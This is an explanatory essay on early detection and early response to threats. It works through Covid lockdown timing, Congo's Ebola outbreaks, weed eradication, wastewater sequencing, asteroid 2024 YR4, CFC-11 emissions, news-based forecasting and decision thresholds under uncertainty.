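All the estimates in the table stop by July 2020. An earlier response leaves more people without immunity, so some of those it saves may catch the virus in a later wave. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had also brought its autumn measures forward. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry does not suggest that the UK's total for the whole pandemic, about 227,000 deaths, would have been lower.

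Czechia is the critics' main example. spiked's *The Covid inquiry is pushing pro-lockdown myths* (2023) describes how the country locked down on 16 March 2020 and held a party on Prague's Charles Bridge on 1 July to celebrate defeating the virus. Covid returned in October. Czechia eventually recorded just over 43,000 deaths, or about 4,000 per million people, compared with about 3,400 per million in the UK.

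An early success does not protect a country that later relaxes its precautions. But delaying an infection can still save a life, since treatment improves and vaccines arrive. Knock and colleagues estimate that the share of infected people who died in England fell from 1.00% to 0.79% during the first wave. If an earlier lockdown had only delayed the infections behind those 23,000 deaths until the autumn, about 18,000 people would have died at the lower rate, nearly 5,000 fewer.

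Postponing infections until after vaccination saves many more lives. The University of Colorado's *Social distancing plus vaccines prevented 800,000 COVID deaths, but at great cost* reports an estimate that people in the United States saved about 800,000 lives by changing their behaviour until vaccines were available. Most of England's second wave came too early for people to be vaccinated first. The long-term benefit of locking down a week earlier is therefore smaller than the first-wave figure, and depends heavily on what the government would have done in the autumn.

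### Two Ebola outbreaks in Congo

In August 2025 a pregnant woman with a fever and bleeding entered the hospital in Bulape, a remote district in the Congolese province of Kasai. She died five days later. The health ministry received an alert on 1 September and declared an outbreak on 4 September, 15 days after she entered the hospital. By then there were 28 suspected cases. Tests had identified the Zaire species of Ebola, which has a licensed vaccine, Ervebo. Congo already had 2,000 doses in Kinshasa.

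New cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo's Ebola outbreak stopped on 26 September. By 5 October there had been 64 confirmed and probable cases, with 43 deaths, according to WHO's *Last Ebola patient in the Democratic Republic of the Congo discharged* (2025). That day, health workers saw 98.6% of the 1,985 contacts they were following. The outbreak officially ended in December.

Congo's next outbreak began in the north-eastern province of Ituri, and officials found it much later. *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), from the World Health Organization (WHO), gives the official timeline. On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness that was killing many people in the Mongbwalu area, including health workers. On 14 May, the national laboratory in Kinshasa, on the other side of the country, analysed 13 blood samples. The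 next day it confirmed the Bundibugyo species of Ebola in eight of them, and the government declared an outbreak.

The three months of undetected spread that AP reported were already over by then. Only about ten days of the detection lag came after WHO's alert, so faster work in Kinshasa would have recovered little of the lost time. Early local tests had been for the Zaire species. Such tests detect a particular stretch of a virus's genetic material, so a test for Zaire can come back negative on a patient dying of Bundibugyo. A negative result may be worse than no test if doctors take it to rule out Ebola.

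Congo had 746 suspected cases within a week of the declaration, according to WHO (2026). The Bulape teams were following about 31 contacts for every case. At the same ratio, 746 cases would mean about 23,000 contacts to find and check each day, in an area where many people were fleeing violence. Some suspected cases would have turned out to be something else, but the task was still far larger than what the Bulape teams had faced.

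The outbreak is now the largest that Congo has recorded. WHO had counted 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths by 29 November 2026, according to Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). The outbreak has stopped growing exponentially. WHO's *Ebola Disease Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026) put the total at 9,704 on 20 October. Between then and 29 November, Congo added about 67 confirmed cases a day, down from about 83 a day in August. The response has evidently slowed the virus, but it is still spreading.

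### Separating late detection from other causes

The two outbreaks differ in more than when they were detected. Bundibugyo has no licensed vaccine, and nobody knows whether Ervebo protects people against it. Ituri and neighbouring North Kivu are war zones, and foreign aid has shrunk. Outbreaks elsewhere help show how much each of these factors matters.

| Outbreak | Licensed vaccine | Size when found | Outcome |
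|---|---|---|---|
| Bulape, 2025 | Yes | 28 suspected cases | Ended at 64 cases |
| Eastern Congo, 2026 | No | 746 suspected cases within a week | 12,366 confirmed cases by 29 November |
| Uganda, 2026 | No | Two confirmed cases in the first week | Ended at 20 cases |
| Kenya, 2026 | No | One imported case | Nine cases by mid-November |
| Nigeria, 2026 | No | One imported case | No further cases found |

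Uganda faced the same virus at the same time, also without a vaccine. ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) records that Uganda announced an end to local transmission on 28 July, after 20 confirmed cases. In Kenya, all eight people who caught the virus after the first imported case were already known contacts. The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026) reports that all 62 contacts of Nigeria's only patient completed 21 days of quarantine. The two earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks, in Uganda in 2007 and Congo in 2012, also ended without a vaccine, each with fewer than 200 cases.

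The lack of a vaccine therefore cannot by itself explain why the Congolese outbreak grew so large. It probably matters more now than at the start, because vaccinating the people around each patient could make up for some of the contacts that tracers miss. Trials of candidate vaccines are under way, and teams reportedly began giving contacts one of them on 30 November.

These comparisons make early detection look more effective than it is, for two reasons. Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria knew which virus to look for because Congo had already identified it. Also, an outbreak that starts from a single imported case may die out by chance, so Nigeria might have avoided a larger outbreak even with a slower response. Chance is a weaker explanation for Bulape, where the outbreak had already passed the usual outbreak threshold when the response began, although superspreading would make it more likely that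 the outbreak died out by chance.

The effects of conflict are harder to separate from those of late detection, because conflict causes some of the delay. People who are fleeing, or who distrust officials, are less likely to bring a sick relative to a clinic. Violence also obstructs the response after detection. In late November, fighting in Ituri kept health teams from reaching some communities, and a group attacked a health centre in Beni shortly after Ebola workers had visited. The 2018 to 2020 outbreak in the same two provinces killed about 2,300 people even though responders had a vaccine that worked. Detecting the 2026 outbreak in February would not have stopped violence from obstructing the response.

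Still, responders have made progress inside the affected region. Officials have brought Mongbwalu, Rwampara and several other early centres of the outbreak under control, according to a United Nations statement in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). In July a WHO official said that rapid response teams in the city of Kisangani had so far prevented onward spread from five imported cases (Dönmez, *WHO says Ebola outbreak in Congo tops 2,400 cases, nearly 1,000 deaths*, 2026). Containment in eastern Congo is clearly possible, at least locally, and early arrival seems to help there too.

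The evidence on reduced aid is the weakest. The United Nations statement mentions late payments to frontline health workers, which have caused tension and slowed the response. Jean Kaseya, the head of the African Union's health agency, called coordination between Congo and its donors "a collective failure". But the Bulape outbreak was contained even though the United States had closed its main aid agency, USAID, two months before it began, so the cuts did not make containment impossible. They may have done more damage in Ituri, where the response needed far more people and money.

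Individual patients are still being detected late. By November the number of laboratories had grown from two to more than two dozen, yet two-thirds of confirmed deaths were still happening outside treatment centres. Tracers were following 81.6% of identified contacts, compared with 98.6% in Bulape, but this percentage is a poor guide when tracers don't know about most of the people at risk. Kaseya said that more than 80% of new cases came from outside the contact lists.

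Late detection probably best explains why the 2026 outbreak was already so large when the response started. Conflict and the lack of a vaccine better explain why stopping it has taken so long. An earlier response would have made both problems easier to handle and would almost certainly have cost less, but nobody can say how many of the 12,366 cases it would have prevented. WHO and Africa CDC say they need $1.576 billion for the next six months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026).

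### Eradicating weeds and other invaders

Invasive species allow a more direct test because the same agency often attacks many separate infestations of different sizes. In *When is eradication of exotic pest plants a realistic goal?* (2002), the ecologists Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn examined 53 infestations of 18 weed species that California's agriculture department had tried to eradicate. Eradication usually succeeded when the weeds covered less than one hectare. It succeeded for about a third of infestations between 1 and 100 hectares, and about a quarter of those between 101 and 1,000. Beyond 1,000 hectares, Rejmánek and Pitcairn considered success very unlikely with realistic resources.

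Eradication becomes much less likely as an infestation grows from half a hectare to ten, while growth from 50 hectares to 500 seems to make less difference. Each group has few cases, though, so the exact relationship between size and success is uncertain. Large projects also take longer, so some that were unfinished in 2002 may have succeeded since.

In *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (2012), Therese Pluess and colleagues analysed a larger dataset of 136 campaigns worldwide against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. Local campaigns succeeded more often than regional or national ones, which supports the importance of size. However, success had no significant relationship with the time between the species' arrival or detection and the start of the campaign, which complicates the argument for speed.

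This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because some species stay in one field for ten years while others cross a region in two. Years since arrival are therefore a poor measure of how far an invasion has spread. Arrival dates are also often guesses, which would hide a real effect of delay. The useful question for a manager is how soon a particular species will spread too far for the available methods to work. If it spreads slowly, there may be plenty of time to confirm its identity and plan a campaign.

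Neither study shows what would have happened without any action. Some tiny infestations would have died out anyway, which makes early action look more effective than it is. Managers may also attempt a very large eradication only when the species is unusually harmful or unusually easy to kill, which could distort the comparison in either direction.

### Outbreaks missing from the record

Researchers mostly study outbreaks that became large enough to attract attention, which can severely distort the evidence. In the earlier example, cutting R from 2 to 1.25 raises the chance of extinction from 50% to 80%. If the virus jumps from animals to people in 100 places and responders reach the first patient in each, about 80 outbreaks die out instead of 50, so the response prevents about 30 epidemics.

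A researcher who studies only the large outbreaks sees the remaining 20. All of them received an early response and grew anyway, so early response looks useless. The data leave out the 30 outbreaks that early response stopped and the 50 in which responders spent money and disrupted people's lives to stop an outbreak that would have ended by itself.

Leaving out the successes makes early action look less effective than it is, and leaving out the unnecessary responses makes it look cheaper than it is. Even a complete list would not show which outbreaks belonged to the 30 and which to the 50, because both kinds look the same afterwards. Researchers can only estimate the numbers by comparing groups, such as places that responded quickly and places that responded slowly to similar first cases.

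The evidence from Ebola and weeds has the same gaps. A villager who dies of Ebola without infecting anyone may never appear in Congo's count of 17 recorded outbreaks. A farmer who digs up an unfamiliar plant may have stopped an invasion or removed a plant that would never have spread, and will probably not report it either way. The single case in Nigeria was recorded because the whole region was already on alert.

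A fairer test would require health and farming agencies to log every alert when it arrives, record the response and its cost, and follow up whether or not an outbreak or invasion occurs. The study of Covid-19 at British universities came closer to this than most because it included universities that had no large outbreak as well as those that had one.

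## Detecting a problem while it is small

An early sign of trouble helps only if someone can distinguish it from similar but harmless signs, which is often harder than noticing it. Dangerous events are rare, so even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms.

### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

The probability that an alarm reflects a real threat depends on three numbers. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the detector raises an alarm when the threat is present. *Specificity* is the probability that it raises no alarm when the threat is absent. The *base rate* is how often the threat is present in whatever the detector examines.

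Suppose a laboratory tests a million samples for a dangerous virus that is present in one sample in 10,000. The test has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags 99 of the 100 samples with the virus, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 samples without it, which is 9,999. Only about 1% of the 10,098 alarms are therefore real.

Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate (one minus the specificity), then

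P(threat given an alarm) = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

When the base rate b is tiny, lowering the false alarm rate f increases the share of alarms that are real far more than raising the sensitivity s does. In this example, perfect sensitivity would add only one real alarm. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so about half of all alarms would be real.

The original alarm is still informative because it raises the probability of a threat a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%. That increase easily justifies a second test but does little to justify closing a city.

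Base rates also vary from place to place, so the same result can call for different reactions. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) gives American examples. Anthrax in the wastewater of Uvalde, Texas, is unremarkable because the bacterium is probably widespread in the local environment. Japanese encephalitis virus in Miami would justify an investigation. Nipah virus in Nashville would probably be a laboratory error, so officials should retest first.

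### Screening first, then confirming

The usual remedy is to screen everything with a cheap, sensitive test, then run a stricter, more expensive confirmatory test on whatever it flags. Suppose the confirmatory test has 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

| Stage | Samples with the virus | Samples without it | Share with the virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by screening | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
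| Flagged by both tests | 94 | 10 | 90% |

Using the confirmatory test alone on all million samples would produce about 1,000 false alarms and 95 true detections. If screening costs $10 a sample and confirmation $500, this would cost $500 million, compared with about $15 million for screening every sample and confirming only the positives.

The screening test has to be sensitive because nobody retests the samples it marks negative. The calculation also assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Suppose 1% of the false alarms come from contamination in the laboratory. The confirmatory test would find the contaminating virus too, adding about 100 false alarms to the final list, so fewer than half of the alarms on that list would be real. Taking a fresh sample protects against this kind of error better than running a more precise test on the old one.

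### Known signatures and anomalies

A detector can look for the signature of a particular threat or for anything out of the ordinary. The standard signature test for a virus is PCR, which copies one chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. Alessandro Zulli, who has designed dozens of these tests, compares PCR to a computer's search function in SecureBio's *Metagenomics*. It is quick and cheap, but the user needs to know which word to search for. (SecureBio is an American nonprofit. Its detection team was called the Nucleic Acid Observatory until March 2026.)

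The genetic signatures that tests look for go out of date as viruses evolve. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Pray, Roguet and colleagues, 2026) describes two unrelated measles cases in Wisconsin in February 2026, in areas with different sewage plants. The state ran one of the country's most widely used PCR tests on sewage from both areas. In one area, the test detected the virus from a single patient among about 30,000 residents, on the same day that officials learned of the case. In the other, it found no virus in eight samples, although the patient was at home and infectious throughout.

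The second patient had a strain with a mutation in the genetic sequence that the test targets. When the developers designed the test in 2025, fewer than 2% of the available sequences of that measles type had the mutation. Between the test's release and February 2026, 75% did. Officials discovered the fault only because they already knew about the patient from an ordinary laboratory diagnosis. Without that diagnosis, eight negative results would have looked reassuring, much as the early negative tests did in Congo's 2026 Ebola outbreak.

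Repairing a signature can take months, as it did for mpox clade Ib, a new strain that lacks the whole segment an existing test targeted. According to Zulli, the clade Ib outbreak began in September 2023, scientists identified the strain in January 2024, and the first validated PCR test for it appeared in August 2024.

Anomaly detection can find threats that nobody has listed, if there is a good record of what is normal. In November 2020, British laboratories noticed a growing number of Covid-19 tests in which two of the three target genes came up positive and the third did not. The cause was the Alpha variant, which had lost a piece of the third gene. It took weeks to work this out, and by the time officials published their explanation on 21 December, Alpha already made up more than half of the circulating virus in the UK.

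Many unusual sequences are harmless, so a detector can correctly flag an anomaly that poses no threat. SecureBio's partners, sampling downstream of an international airport, once found a mumps virus with several mismatches to the circulating strains. It exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so it had probably come from a recently vaccinated traveller (SecureBio 2026, March update). A search for genetic engineering found an altered cytomegalovirus that came from vaccine research near one of the sampling sites.

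Anomaly detection misses threats that resemble their background. A dangerous bacterium that differs from a common gut microbe by a few genes might not stand out, whereas a test for those genes would find it at once. It makes sense to use both methods, especially since an anomaly that turns out to be a threat can become a new signature to test for.

### How wastewater sequencing works

*Metagenomic sequencing* reads the genetic material of everything in a sample instead of searching for one organism. Applied to sewage, it can cover a whole city without anyone having to visit a doctor. The largest American effort is CASPER, a network of university laboratories, SecureBio and others. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples that CASPER collected from 27 sites between December 2023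 and December 2025.

The process has four steps.

1. **Sampling.** Staff at a treatment plant collect incoming sewage, typically in small amounts over 24 hours so that the sample reflects a full day.
2. **Sequencing.** A laboratory concentrates the viruses, extracts their RNA or DNA, and reads it in short fragments called *reads*. CASPER typically generates about a billion pairs of reads per sample, as SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* explains.
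3. **Flagging.** Software compares the reads with known pathogens and raises an alert for any on a list of concern. It also looks for *chimeras*, reads that appear to join genetic material from different sources, which can be a sign of engineering.
4. **Review.** Analysts reconstruct the sequence around a flagged read and decide whether it has a harmless explanation. If not, they notify health officials.

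The sequencing is untargeted, but much of the flagging still relies on signatures. A completely unfamiliar natural virus would appear in the data but wouldn't match any list or contain any join. One way to find it is to look for sequences that become steadily more common each week, which takes a lot of data.

Reviewing flagged reads also involves screening and confirmation. As the volume of data grew, flagged reads threatened to overwhelm SecureBio's analysts, so AI models now handle the clear-cut ones. SecureBio reports that this has cut the human workload by about 80%. This is safe only if the models almost never dismiss a real threat. Engineered outbreaks are too rare for SecureBio to measure how often this happens, so it has to test the system with planted examples.

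In Wisconsin, untargeted sequencing found the measles strain that the PCR test had missed, with five reads perfectly matching the second patient's virus. CASPER also detected what was apparently a single measles case among more than a million people in the Chicago area. This was impressive but slow. The plant collected the sample on 14 September 2025, and the analysis found measles 19 days later, on 3 October, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service. These successes alone can't establish the system's sensitivity because, as SecureBio points out, that would require knowing how many other monitored areas had measles cases that it missed.

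### Sequencing depth and the share of people infected

How early a new virus becomes visible depends on the number of reads and on how much of the virus reaches the sample. Let A be the share of reads that come from the virus in a week when 1% of the population catches it. If a laboratory makes n reads a week and i% of people are infected that week, it should get about n × A × i reads of the virus. Adding up the weeks gives n × A × c, where c is the percentage of people infected so far. If analysts need K reads of the virus to notice it, the number of reads required each week is

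n = K / (A × c)

Detecting the virus when a tenth as many people have caught it therefore takes ten times as many reads.

The difficulty is that A is tiny and varies enormously. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, by Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, estimated A from local infection rates and sequencing data from four earlier studies. For the Covid-19 virus, A ranged from 3.8 in ten billion to 2.4 in ten million, a more than 600-fold difference. The cause might be stormwater in the sewers, the time sewage spends in the pipes or the laboratory's methods. It isn't safe to assume that A at a new site will be similar to A at another.

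Suppose a laboratory produces a billion reads a week and needs 100 reads of a virus to detect it. Using the most favourable figure for Covid-19, it would detect the virus after about 0.4% of people had caught it, but using the least favourable, it would never collect enough reads. Norovirus, which people shed heavily in faeces, is much easier to detect. On the best estimate, the laboratory would detect it after about nine infections per million people, although chance would matter a great deal at such low numbers.

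The threshold of 100 reads is only an assumption. Analysts recognised measles in Wisconsin from five reads, because they knew what measles looks like and had a patient's virus to compare the reads with. With a threshold of five, the favourable Covid-19 estimate would fall to about one person in 5,000. It might take many more reads to convince anyone that an unfamiliar virus is present.

Grimm and colleagues also estimated the annual cost of monitoring one site with a threshold of 100 reads. The width of each range reflects how much the estimate depends on which earlier study's data they used.

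| Virus and method | Detection by 1% infected | Detection by 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, untargeted | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Covid-19, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Covid-19, with enrichment | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

*Enrichment* uses probes that pull out the genetic material of about 40 known respiratory viruses before sequencing. It makes Covid-19 far cheaper to detect but, like signature-based detection, might miss a new virus.

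In April 2025, the Nucleic Acid Observatory put the price of sequencing at under $1,000 per billion pairs of reads, an eighth of its estimate two years earlier. It calculated that three full runs a week on a large sequencing machine would typically detect a virus that sheds like influenza before about 2% of people in the monitored areas had caught it. A one-year grant of $3 million was meant to pay for roughly that much sequencing. Detection at 2% might be early enough for a mild virus, but it is very late for a deadly one whose cases double every few days.

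Faster results can help as much as deeper sequencing. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million to cut the time from sample to result from 14 days to three, and to raise weekly output to 80 billion pairs of reads. SecureBio's fastest result by March 2026 had taken seven days. If infections double every three days, an outbreak grows 25-fold in 14 days but only twofold in three. A virus that had infected 0.4% of people on the day of sampling would have infected about 10% by the time a 14-day result arrived. The laboratory would need about 13 times as many reads to gain as much from deeper sequencing as from cutting the wait to three days. For a disease that doubles every two weeks, it would need only about 70% more.

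Sampling travellers could give even earlier warning, since many new diseases arrive by air. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes spending up to $100 million a year on a national system in the US. Of this, $44 million would pay for nasal swabs at 20 airports, which IFP expects to detect a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers have caught it. Another $10 million would pay for testing aircraft wastewater at six airports, which IFP expects to detect the virus before 0.04% have caught it. Both percentages come from simulations, so they are subject to the same uncertainty about how much virus ends up in a sample.

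Sewage sequencing is most valuable for diseases that doctors would be slow to notice. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) compared environmental sampling, wearable sensors and monitoring of people with symptoms in a model of a deployed military population. Environmental sampling detected a virus like the original Covid-19 strain fastest, but its lead shrank when the disease spread very quickly, when people became infectious soon after catching it, or when it made nearly everyone visibly ill.

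### A warning that rose and then vanished

The ATLAS telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and automated systems soon found a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. By late January the probability was above 1%, the threshold at which the International Asteroid Warning Network issues a notice and coordinates observations around the world (ESA, 2025).

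ESA's estimate kept rising until 18 February, when it peaked at 2.8%, according to the agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). Scientific American's *‘City Killer’ Asteroid’s Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (2025) reports that NASA's estimate reached 3.1%. New observations halved ESA's figure the next day, and it fell to 0.16% by 21 February and 0.001% by 25 February.

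It is normal for the estimated chance of an asteroid impact to rise before it falls. Early observations leave a long stretch of space where the asteroid might be on the date of the possible impact. Suppose the stretch is a million kilometres long, every point on it is equally likely, and Earth, about 12,800 km wide, lies somewhere inside. The chance of impact is then about 1.3%. If better observations shrink the stretch to 450,000 km and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 2.8%. Further observations will probably shrink the stretch until Earth lies outside it, and the chance then falls to almost nothing.

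If an estimate of 2.8% is sound, further observations should eventually move it to zero about 97 times out of 100 and to certainty about three times, which still averages 2.8%. It would therefore be a mistake to extend the rising line and predict a probability of 10% in March. Astronomers were right to raise the alarm in January, even though there was no threat.

When asteroid 2024 YR4 faded from view, it still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. Most people assumed that nobody would see it again until 2028, but astronomers found two brief opportunities to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. Farnocchia, Burdanov and colleagues report in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* that these observations cut the uncertainty more than 30-fold. The asteroid will miss the Moon by more than 20,000 km, according to ESA's *Asteroid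 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

Astronomers could wait for better estimates because well-understood physics governs an asteroid's motion, and another month of observation does little harm when the possible impact is seven years away. Waiting a month is more dangerous in an epidemic, which could grow a thousandfold in that time.

### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

Monitoring can also expose a problem that people are hiding. CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to end its production by 2010. Scientists continued to measure its concentration at remote stations around the world, and it should have kept falling at a predictable rate.

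In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They had to check whether a change in how the atmosphere mixed could explain the slowdown. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which suggested a new source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall together with other industrial chemicals. The team estimated that annual emissions had grown by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, although countries were reporting almost no production. Changes in the atmosphere might have accounted for up to half of that increase.

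The global measurements could not show who was responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 in foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of extra emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was roughly 40% to 60% of the global increase. Too few stations were close enough to other regions to locate the rest.

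China stepped up inspections and enforcement. Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the increase. The timing strongly suggests that exposure and enforcement caused the fall, though the measurements alone cannot prove it.

Scientists could recognise this anomaly because they knew precisely what to expect, but the 2018 paper still came about five years after the extra emissions began. The ozone layer changes slowly enough for a correction after five years to prevent most of the damage, but a five-year delay in detecting a new virus would be far too long.

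### Filtering the news

Some catastrophes would show up first in news reports and online discussions rather than in laboratory tests. Sentinel, a small nonprofit, tries to detect these. Its software collects millions of news items a week, language models select the ones that might matter, and a team of forecasters reviews what is left and estimates the probabilities of possible outcomes. Sentinel publishes the results in a weekly newsletter.

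In *Sentinel* (2025), founders Rai Sur and Nuño Sempere describe a plan to monitor about 100,000 Reddit forums. Even a shallow reading costs about 50 cents per forum, or $50,000 to read them all once. They have found that a cheaper model can make the first pass and send only the promising material to a more expensive one. The forecasters then check the models' findings.

In November 2025, Sentinel ran on about $300,000 a year. It had raised $700,000 towards a planned budget of about $1.6 million. Five part-time forecasters cost roughly $85,000 a year, which is little compared with almost any laboratory programme.

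Sur and Sempere report a *Brier score* of 0.1777. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Sur and Sempere acknowledge that it is unclear what to compare their score with, since they do not select questions for difficulty. On questions where the event happens 23% of the time, a forecaster who always answered 23% would get about the same score.

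The bigger limitation is that Brier scores barely measure skill at spotting rare catastrophes. For events that happen 1% of the time, a forecaster who correctly gives each a 1% chance scores 0.0099 on average, while one who always forecasts 0% scores 0.0100. It would take a very long record to tell the two apart by their scores, although only the first would ever give a warning.

The score also covers only the questions that forecasters chose to answer. If the language models discard the first report of a new disease, nobody makes a forecast and the score does not drop. Sentinel could estimate how often this happens by having forecasters read a random sample of discarded items, or by planting old reports from real crises and counting how many reach the team. Recording how far ahead of major newspapers and official agencies each warning came would also be useful, since a correct forecast is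 of little use to people who already know about the threat.

Linch Zhang had proposed a similar organisation in *Early-warning Forecasting Center* (2022). Zhang wanted a standing team of exceptional forecasters to look for signs of large catastrophes in the near future, so that people working on those dangers could redirect money and effort in time. Forecasters who predict only weeks or months ahead also benefit from soon learning whether they were right. Sentinel has turned much of this idea into a working service and added automated filtering, which was far less capable when Zhang wrote. It also planned to run its own emergency response but scaled that back in 2025 for lack of money. For now, it mostly relies on others to act, as Zhang's proposed centre would have.

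### Threats that resist detection

Slow threats can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Suppose a harmful trend adds 1% a year to a quantity that also varies randomly by about 10% from year to year. The estimated trend typically takes about 17 years of annual measurements to reach twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a trend seriously. Halving the random variation, with better instruments or more stations, shortens the wait to about 11 years. People may also adjust their idea of normal as the trend continues and stop noticing the change.

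Delayed threats cause harm long after they begin. The Nucleic Acid Observatory worries particularly about a virus like HIV that spreads faster. If infections doubled every month and symptoms took a year to appear, about 4,000 people would be infected when the first patient fell ill. If doctors needed ten patients to recognise a pattern, about 40,000 people would be infected by then. Sequencing could in principle find such a virus before anyone had symptoms, but sewage may be a poor place to look. Grimm and colleagues could not rule out that some of the apparent HIV in their sewage samples came from altered viruses used in laboratories. Sequencing donated blood might work better, and SecureBio has begun to study it.

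Concealed threats are harder to detect because someone is trying to hide them. The best defence may be to measure something the threat cannot avoid producing, such as the CFC-11 that the foam manufacturers could leave out of their records but still released into the air. An attacker who knew how chimera detection works might design a virus without telltale joins, but the virus would still have to multiply to cause a pandemic, which is why growth is monitored as well. SecureBio plans to pay outside experts to look for such gaps in its system.

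Natural threats can also go unnoticed. Astronomers found the asteroid 2024 YR4 two days after its closest approach to Earth, as Universe Today's *As Expected, the Threat from 2024 YR4 has Essentially Dropped to Zero* points out. If it had been on a collision course on that pass, it would have hit Earth before anyone knew it existed.

Some threats move too fast for earlier detection to help much. A long-range nuclear missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and officials would spend part of that time checking whether the warning was real. A better sensor might give them only a few more minutes.

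## False alarms and when waiting is better

Acting on a warning that is probably wrong can be worthwhile if the response has only minor downsides and delay could do serious harm, while waiting can be better even when a warning is probably right if the response itself would do enough harm. A simple rule covers both cases, though it needs adjusting when better evidence is on its way.

### The action threshold

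Suppose that a threat is real with probability p, and that responding now costs C whether or not it is real. If the threat is real, it causes a loss of L₁ after an immediate response and L₂ after a later one, where L₂ includes the cost of the later response. Acting now has an expected cost of C + pL₁, and waiting has an expected cost of pL₂. Acting now is therefore better if

p × (L₂ − L₁) > C

The *action threshold* is the probability at which the two sides are equal, C/(L₂ − L₁).

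In the foot-and-mouth model that Anderson cites, a small outbreak costs £20 million on average and a large one £440 million. Suppose a vet finds blisters on a cow, the chance of foot-and-mouth is only 1%, and waiting for the laboratory would turn a small outbreak into a large one. Acting at once saves 1% of the £420 million difference, or £4.2 million, on average. If closing the local livestock markets for two days costs £1 million and is enough to prevent the large outbreak, it is well worth doing. The closures would pay for themselves at any chance above about 0.24%, so they would be worthwhile even with 400 false alarms for every real outbreak.

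Suppose that a hospital might flood. Moving its frailest patients to another town would kill 12 of them, while 20 would die if they stayed and the flood came. Moving them therefore saves lives on average only if the chance of a flood is above 12/20, or 60%. At 50%, an average of ten would die if they stayed, compared with 12 if they left. But if moving them upstairs would kill one and save 15 of the 20 in a flood, that would be worth doing at any chance above about 7%. A 50% chance of a flood would then justify moving the patients upstairs but not to another town.

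Officials should count any loss of trust among the harms of acting, since people who have obeyed several needless orders may ignore the next one. The probability will often be a guess, but a rough guess may be enough. With a threshold of 0.24%, officials don't need to settle whether the chance of foot-and-mouth is 1% or 10%, because both are above it.

### Option value

The rule assumes that officials will know no more next month than they do today. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, independently in the same year, considered whether to build on wild land when planners expect to learn more about its value. Building destroys the wilderness for good, while leaving it alone keeps both choices open. They showed that a planner who ignores what he may learn over the next few years will be too ready to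 build. Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open *option value*, or *quasi-option value*.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a fungus in an orchard is a dangerous species, and a laboratory test will identify it in a month. Felling the trees costs £100,000. If the fungus is dangerous, felling a month late adds £50,000 of damage, and never felling leads to £1 million of damage. Without the test, an official should fell the trees now, because felling them in a month would cost £110,000 on average and never felling them would cost £200,000 on average. If the test is available, the official can wait and fell the trees only if the fungus is dangerous, which costs an average of £30,000 (20% of £150,000).

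Within a month, a similar fungus in a second orchard will have spread too far to stop, and if it is dangerous it will do £400,000 of damage. Officials can seal off the orchard for that month at a cost of £10,000, then spend another £90,000 to eradicate the fungus. Without the laboratory, they should do nothing, because the expected damage of £80,000 is less than the £100,000 cost of the full programme. With the laboratory, they should seal off the orchard at once and pay for eradication only if the fungus proves dangerous, which costs £28,000 on average.

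The chance to learn more is a reason to wait in the first orchard, where the laboratory's result is useless once the trees have been cut down, and a reason to act early in the second, where the result is useless once the fungus has escaped.

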